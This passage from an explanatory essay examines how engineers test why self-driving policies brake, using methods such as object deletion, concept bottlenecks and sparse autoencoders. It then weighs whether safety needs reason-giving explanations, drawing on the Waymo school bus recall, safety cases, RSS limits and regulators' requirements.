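It is less clear that the maps became more accurate. In one town, the share of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights that the map covered rose from 9% to 30%. But the share of the map that fell on those objects stayed at about 2%. If the map covers three times as much of the objects and is no better aimed, the highlighted area must have grown roughly threefold too. (This is only approximate, because the figures are rounded averages.)

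Mirzaie and Rosenhahn describe the link between interpretability and fewer infractions as a correlation. The loss may have reduced infractions by making the network use more of the image, even if the objects highlighted on the map don't cause the car to brake. Blacking out the highlighted pedestrians and checking whether the car still brakes would test whether it was braking for them.

### Deleting other road users

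Some models receive a list of road users with their positions and speeds instead of an image, which makes it easy to delete one road user without leaving a black patch. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used such deletions to test models that predict the path of Waymo's recording vehicle. These models don't drive, but they learn from recordings in a similar way to driving policies.

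Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user that influenced the vehicle. One person's mark was enough to count a road user as influential, because the researchers wanted to be sure that the unmarked road users were irrelevant. Only 13% of road users received a mark. The researchers then deleted different groups of road users and measured how the prediction error changed in each scene. The error is the ADE of the best of six predicted paths, and the table averages over all the models.

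| Deleted road users | Average change in error, up or down (m) |
|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All the irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

Deleting relevant road users changed the predictions nearly three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. But deleting all the irrelevant ones changed the predictions almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones. The change was 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. Comparing average errors would have hidden this. The average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because its predictions improved in 43% of scenes and got worse in others.

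These changes don't prove that the models had learned the wrong causes. Deleting 87% of the road users leaves an unusually empty street, and the models may predict badly in scenes unlike their training data. The labels are also imperfect. In a queue of five cars, the labellers only had to mark the car directly in front, so it could have been reasonable for a model to react when the car at the head of the queue was deleted.

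Roelofs and colleagues also found that, in some scenes, deleting the irrelevant road users made the models predict paths that broke the rules of the road layout, even though the models still had a detailed map. They suggest that the models were using other vehicles as a shortcut to work out where the road was. A model could depend on a row of parked cars to find the edge of the road, even if a driver passing them might never mention them as a reason for her path.

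Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's average error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and its sensitivity to irrelevant deletions from 0.226 to 0.183.

### Policies that must use named concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for meaningful parts, a developer can build them in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from them:

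$$a = h\big(g_1(o),\, g_2(o),\, \dots,\, g_m(o)\big)$$

Here $g_1(o)$ might be the probability that a pedestrian is waiting, and $g_2(o)$ the probability of a speed bump. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) explains that developers usually train the concepts on human labels and an expert can correct a mistaken concept while the model is in use. At the crosswalk, an engineer could set the pedestrian concept to zero, keep everything else unchanged, and see whether the car still slows.

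An early driving system by Chen and colleagues, from 2015, used a network to estimate quantities such as lane curvature and the distance to the car in front, which a simple controller then turned into steering. According to Kim and Canny, passing everything through these quantities made control at least 40% less accurate and provided only a limited vocabulary for explanations.

The second half of the model, from concepts to output, can also be hard to follow. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out that this step is often either opaque or simplified in a way that makes it less accurate. They approximate it with small decision trees that a person can read.

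Even when the second half of the network is readable, the first half may predict a concept from the wrong cue. If every labelled crosswalk with a pedestrian also has a bump, the network can learn to predict "pedestrian waiting" from the bump. Setting that concept to zero would then stop the car from slowing, which would seem to prove that it slows for pedestrians. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the raw input to add or remove the concept itself. The engineer needs to do both, because correcting the prediction shows how the concept affects braking, while editing the input shows what the network bases its prediction on.

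### Searching for features in an ordinary network

Most driving networks have no named concepts, and their individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these. It rewrites the driving network's internal state $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$x \approx W z, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ entries of } z \text{ above zero}$$

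Each column of $W$ is a feature, represented as a direction in the network's internal state, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that feature is active. Nobody labels the features in advance, so a researcher finds out what one does by changing its entry in $z$, converting the result back into an internal state, and running the driving network from there.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used an autoencoder to study a planner that proposes 50 paths and chooses the one it scores best. The planner's inputs are one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. The autoencoder has 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting.

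This is good evidence that the feature can cause braking, but it doesn't show what the feature represents. Feature 137 belongs to a group of features that are most active when the car is driving fast and straight, so it may reflect the car's speed more than anything on the road.

To connect features to the scene, the researchers used an image-editing model to turn green lights red and add stop signs or pedestrians, keeping the recorded motion and route the same. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. They then manually raised the features that responded most to each edit. If a feature rises when a pedestrian appears, and the planner uses it to brake for pedestrians, raising it should increase braking.

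The two effects matched poorly, with the same direction in 61% of cases (about 50% would be expected by chance) and a correlation of 0.172. We therefore can't infer much about why the planner brakes from a feature's response to an added pedestrian. Observing the features during ordinary driving was no better, since whether a feature tended to be active when the planner braked predicted the direction of its real effect for only 57% of features.

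Zeroing features can improve a planner even when nobody knows what they mean. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied GTRS, a planner that rates possible paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. They measured each feature's influence by replacing its value with its average and seeing how much each rating changed. One feature seemed to have a bad influence on several ratings, and two others were closely correlated with it. The table shows the results of setting all three to zero, with scores from 0 to 1.

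| Score on the NAVSIM benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoids at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Part of the gain only repairs damage from adding the autoencoder, since the original planner scored 0.524. The rest is an improvement over the original planner, achieved without retraining, although the car became more cautious and made less progress. But Motzkus and Bernhard don't assign a human meaning to the three features, so an engineer would know that the features made the planner take more risks, but not what in the scene activated them.

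The researchers did find meanings for some other features. Several respond to a car ahead, and one of these, number 58, affects the rating for obeying traffic lights. They think the planner learned to associate cars ahead with traffic lights because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. That association could mislead the planner when the car in front runs the light. The same group of features had a much stronger effect on the collision ratings when the path being considered would have hit the car ahead, which is what a developer would want.

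In another planner, iPAD, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the features at all. iPAD would apparently brake just as hard with a lorry close behind, even if the drivers it learned from would have braked more gently.

### Why this action and not another

A passenger who asks why the car braked usually wants to know why it didn't just keep going. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, answer questions of this form, "why A rather than B?", by tracing the choice back to training. Their policy learned in CARLA by trial and error, with some demonstrations from a rule-based teacher. It isn't a neural network. It sorts every situation by seven coarse features, such as its speed and the distance to an object, and keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every step, it updates one entry:

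$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The researchers log every update, so they can replay the training exactly with some updates left out. They look for bad experiences, such as colliding, leaving the road, or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

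In one decision at a junction, the policy preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight on. The replay traced this preference to a single moment in training episode 435, when the policy had accelerated straight on in the same situation and left the road. Braking and steering left led by 6.14 points with that experience in the log, but accelerating straight on led by 1.49 without it. When the experience was kept but its penalty was set to zero, braking and steering left still led by 0.48, so most of the preference came from the penalty.

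Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such decisions, each shortly before a policy trained on an edited log failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralizing a small group of bad experiences made the original policy choose the failing policy's action. At least half of these groups contained only one experience. Removing the same number of bad experiences at random never changed the choice. On the full driving task, the original policy reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but from none when the replay left out all the bad experiences of the last 1,200 episodes.

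The last comparison is less striking than it looks, because those experiences made up 22% of the updates and the researchers didn't test removing the same number of ordinary ones. The best two actions also often had nearly equal values, so a small change could reverse the choice. The original policy reached the situations in question in only 38 of 140 cases.

This kind of explanation shows where a preference came from, not what the policy is responding to now. For a policy trained by behaviour cloning, it would mean finding the recordings from which the policy learned to slow at crosswalks. Exact replay isn't available for a large network, so a researcher would have to retrain it or estimate the effect of each recording. Even then, if those recordings all contained both a pedestrian and a bump, the researcher couldn't tell from them whether the policy slows for the pedestrian, the bump or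 both.

### From a feature to the expert's reason

Suppose an engineer finds a feature that becomes active when a pedestrian waits at the crosswalk, and finds that raising its activation makes the car slow down. She would need more evidence both to call it a pedestrian feature and to conclude that the policy slows for the same reason as the driver.

First, the feature has to carry the pedestrian's effect on the speed. Responding to pedestrians and causing braking are separate facts, and Gagvani and colleagues measured them separately. To connect them, the engineer can add a pedestrian to the image while holding the feature at the value it had without one. If $\Delta$ is the normal reduction in speed and $\Delta_{\text{held}}$ the reduction with the feature held, then

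$$\text{share carried by the feature} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{held}}}{\Delta}$$

If the pedestrian normally makes the car slow by 4 metres per second, but by only 1 when the feature is held fixed, the feature accounts for three quarters of the effect. A low share would mean that the policy slows for pedestrians mostly in some other way, even if the feature seems to fit well.

She also has to test what the feature responds to, using scenes that separate the driver's reason from things that resemble it. The table lists the results that would be consistent with a driver who slows only for people about to cross.

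| Scene | Feature | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian about to cross, no bump | Active | Slows |
| Bump, no pedestrian | Inactive | Unchanged |
| Life-size figure on an advertising board | Inactive | Unchanged |
| Person at the kerb waiting for a bus | Inactive | Unchanged |

The speed column should come from closed-loop tests. The engineer should also test on new streets, because a feature can pass in the scenes where she found it and fail elsewhere.

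Finally, the engineer can't find the driver's reason by looking inside the policy, so they also need the driver's own simulator runs through these scenes. If the driver goes past the person waiting for a bus without slowing but the policy slows, the feature probably represents anyone near the kerb, which is only part of the driver's reason.

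## Whether safety requires explanation by reasons

Explaining one kind of braking with tests like these takes a lot of work. A company whose cars crash less often than human drivers could reasonably ask why it should run the tests, since its passengers are just as safe whether or not anybody knows why the cars slow down.

### Judging a machine by its performance

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the developers of modern neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, and that asking someone to explain a hiring decision forces them to make up a story. Neural networks are similarly hard to explain, because whatever allows one to recognize a pedestrian is spread over a huge number of learned values. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) repeats his proposal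 to regulate algorithms by how they perform instead. For self-driving cars, that means asking whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people should have some right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they object to demanding a kind of explanation that people never give. A judge, for example, explains a sentence by giving reasons, without having to describe what her neurons were doing.

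Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses the way the parts work together, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. "Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house" is an intentional explanation, and most people would want nothing more. They argue that explanations of algorithms should be of a similar kind. A stricter standard could keep useful systems out of the areas where they would help most.

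On this view, a driving policy should be explained by a statement such as "it slowed because someone was about to cross", not by a description of its internal features. But Zerilli and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be useful without being true. An untrue explanation may be acceptable when a committee explains why it bought new equipment, but it is more dangerous when an engineer relies on it to predict where a car will stop.

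*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. Some evidence suggests that people overestimate human transparency. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

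The first premise is only partly right about driving. Drivers are often wrong about what would have changed their actions, but they are fairly reliable about what they intended. The explanations that driving models generate, by contrast, sometimes have almost no effect on the path. The second premise is weaker, since our tolerance of opacity in people may depend on having other grounds for trusting them.

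### How a fleet differs from a driver

A driving examiner watches a learner on a few streets for less than an hour, then lets her drive anywhere. This works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will almost certainly stop for one in a red coat, or for a child in a costume. A learned policy that stopped in the same test might have been responding to a speed bump rather than the pedestrian. An explanation of the policy would have to support predictions about untested situations, as the examiner's knowledge of people does for human drivers.

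Cars that run the same policy also fail together. If each of 3,000 drivers has a 1% chance per year of picking up some dangerous habit, about 30 will do so in a typical year. If 3,000 cars run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update introduces the habit, then in 99 years out of 100 no car has it, and in the other year all 3,000 do. The average is the same, but the bad year is much worse, and one undetected cause is enough to produce it. Shared software also makes repair easier, because a company can correct every car within days.

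Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on different grounds. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, so an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That description is accurate as far as it goes, but to repair the system, an engineer needs to know that its design relied heavily on one sensor.

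They add that people are more responsible for algorithms than for each other's brains, because people can choose how an algorithm works and change it later. Their other argument is about "proper black boxes", networks whose internal features don't correspond to anything we can put into words. Explaining such a network by reasons would give only an approximation, and they argue that nobody could verify whether it was faithful.

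This last step seems too strong. Even if an engineer can't interpret any of a policy's features, she can still change the scene and check whether the car responds as the explanation predicts.

Günther and Kasirzadeh want explanations of the design, and those explanations may not mention reasons at all. Someone can therefore accept their case for a higher standard and still doubt that a car needs to explain its actions the way a driver would.

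### Robotaxis and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the bus's other side. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

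In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to software features meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses, rather than to a failure to recognize the bus or its signals. In some cases, while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on to clear the path.

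Those features had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the system sometimes concluded that it was impeding a priority vehicle when it should have stayed where it was.

Based on this diagnosis, Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over remaining stopped for a school bus with its signals on. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Training the system on more pictures of school buses would probably have helped little, since these cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus.

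A second incident shows why outward behaviour isn't enough. On 12 January 2026, after the update, another Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and then passed it while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It reports that the car had sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and that the assistant answered "No". Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

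The two robotaxis did much the same thing on video, but changing the priority given to other vehicles would not have prevented the second incident. Preventing it might require better training or a clearer view for remote assistants, or a rule that keeps one mistaken answer from overriding what the car has detected.

Finding one cause did not end the problem either. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and NHTSA wants to determine what caused them. Waymo says it has significantly improved the behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

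The evidence partly supports Hinton's side. Waymo found the first known school bus event through routine monitoring of its fleet, and its engineers began looking for a cause because the rate of such events had gone up. A company can also reduce a risk before it has a repair. NHTSA reports that when Waymo recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water, it tightened its weather restrictions before it had finished a remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after a recall over closed construction zones, according to the agency. Waymo could tell from performance data that its cars were mishandling school buses, but its engineers had to find the cause to choose a repair that let the cars keep driving near them.

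### Where explanations enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car can operate safely in Austin", and divides it into narrower ones, such as "the car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks". Each narrow claim needs evidence, such as test results, a record of miles driven or an analysis of the design. Industries such as nuclear power and railways used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for automated cars.

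Miles driven are the most direct evidence, but for rare events they accumulate slowly. If deaths occur at a rate $r$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, a company needs enough miles to make this probability 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so showing that Waymo's cars match them would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation, so the test would take almost three years at that pace. Waymo began replacing the release that caused the school bus problem after 11 weeks, enough time to drive about 22 million miles.

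Crashes without deaths are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can measure their rate far sooner. Miles driven with earlier software are also relevant if the new version behaves the same way where it matters. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release in question, but those miles could not have revealed the problem because it didn't exist yet. Engineers need to know which behaviour depends on the part they changed to decide how relevant an old record is to new software.

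Explanations can help with this in three ways. One is finding hazards before they occur. An engineer who knows that a car yields to school buses and also avoids getting in their way can build a test for when the two conflict. If she knows only that the car usually stops, she has no particular reason to think of that test.

Explanations can also support predictions about untested situations, such as the crosswalk without a speed bump. After a crash, they help investigators decide whether the same thing could happen elsewhere in the fleet.

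All three uses depend on the explanation being faithful. A false explanation could make a safety case worse than it would be with no explanation, because engineers who believe that a car slows because of pedestrians will stop looking for other causes. An explanation that a policy generates of its own behavior can help engineers choose what to test, but the safety case should rest on the results of those tests.

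None of this requires the policy to share the human expert's reasons, but engineers can still use those reasons as a checklist. If an expert would brake more gently with a lorry behind her, the policy should probably respond to a lorry behind it too, and engineers can test whether it does.

### Limits that need no reasons

Another approach limits what the car may do, whatever its policy's reasons are. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines a safe distance, classifies any shorter distance as dangerous, and prescribes a proper response, such as braking. Under RSS, the party that failed to respond properly is responsible for a crash.

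For a car following another in the same direction, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance as

$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ for its whole response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms sum to the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the distance the front car covers. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

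Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the rear car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the two braking rates are 4 and 8. Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4 \text{ metres},$$

or about two seconds of driving.

A program can check this distance many times a second without an explanation of why the policy chose its path. It doesn't need to predict what the driver in front intends, because the worst case covers all her options within the assumed limits. The rules are also precise enough for mathematical proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, which share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

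The guarantee is only as reliable as the values put into it. With a response time of one second instead of half a second, the safe distance in the example grows to 56.5 metres. If the response time stays at half a second but the front car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the distance shrinks to 32 metres. People have to choose these values, and a very cautious choice may leave gaps that other cars keep filling. The check also fails if the car doesn't detect what is in front of it.

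RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision, which is a narrower goal than driving well. A robotaxi can pass a stopped school bus without coming too close to anything, and Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that prompted its recall. The following-distance rule would not have identified those incidents as failures. A developer could add a rule that the car must stay stopped while a school bus shows its signals, but somebody first has to realize that the rule is necessary and that another part of the software might override it.

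Formal limits reduce how much an explanation has to cover. If a reliable check prevents the car from following too closely, engineers have less need to know why the policy keeps one gap rather than another. They still need to understand decisions that depend on interpreting a situation, such as judging whether a person at the kerb wants to cross.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give reasons a more central role. In a 2018 paper that drew on the debate over autonomous weapons, they proposed two conditions for people to keep meaningful control over a machine that acts without them. The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that what the machine does can be traced back to at least one person who understands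 its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars in 2020. They argued that being in the driver's seat is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. A person who holds the wheel but can't react in time may have little control, while a car that nobody is steering can be under control if it reliably responds to the right reasons. These include a passenger's plan to reach the station and more general reasons, such as society's interest in safe streets, which may have to override the passenger's.

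In the school bus recall, the car was responding to a genuine human reason, since drivers should keep out of the way of buses that are trying to move. It failed the tracking condition because it did not give priority to a more important reason, which was to wait for children. The Austin incident raises the question of tracing. A person did decide that the car could go, but did so from Michigan by wrongly answering a yes-or-no question, and that involvement did not amount to meaningful control.

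The tracking condition is much like the condition for explaining a policy by an expert's reason, because both require the policy to respond to a consideration when circumstances change. But the two conditions concern different people's reasons. If the recorded driver habitually rushed through crosswalks to get home, her reasons could explain the learned policy very well even though the policy failed to track the reasons of pedestrians. The expert's reasons therefore matter for safety only when they are good.

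The theory is weakest in practice, because it doesn't specify how often a car must respond to a reason, or who decides which reason prevails when they conflict. An engineer can test whether a car waits for a school bus, but has to turn "responds to society's interest in safe streets" into a list of such tests before checking it. Tracing is the condition that most clearly requires explanations, since somebody has to understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it.

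### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for records and an account of what went wrong, not a car that gives reasons as it drives. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. These records can establish whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, but not why the car braked. The broader UN rules drafted since then put more weight on a safety case and on monitoring cars in service.

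The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its standard by outcome. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, without assigning blame. They may need to find causes, but the Act doesn't require a reason for each driving decision.

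In the United States, federal law lets NHTSA demand an explanation after something has gone wrong. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible traffic violation. If the video didn't make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA separately asked for causal factors and failure mechanisms. A company that doesn't answer properly risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

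A company whose policy turns camera images directly into a path might find this letter hard to answer, because its software may never produce a separate prediction for each road user. A sentence the policy generated about its own behavior would be a poor substitute. The company could instead rerun the recorded scene with the stop arm erased, or with the bus's lights off, and send NHTSA the path the policy planned each time.
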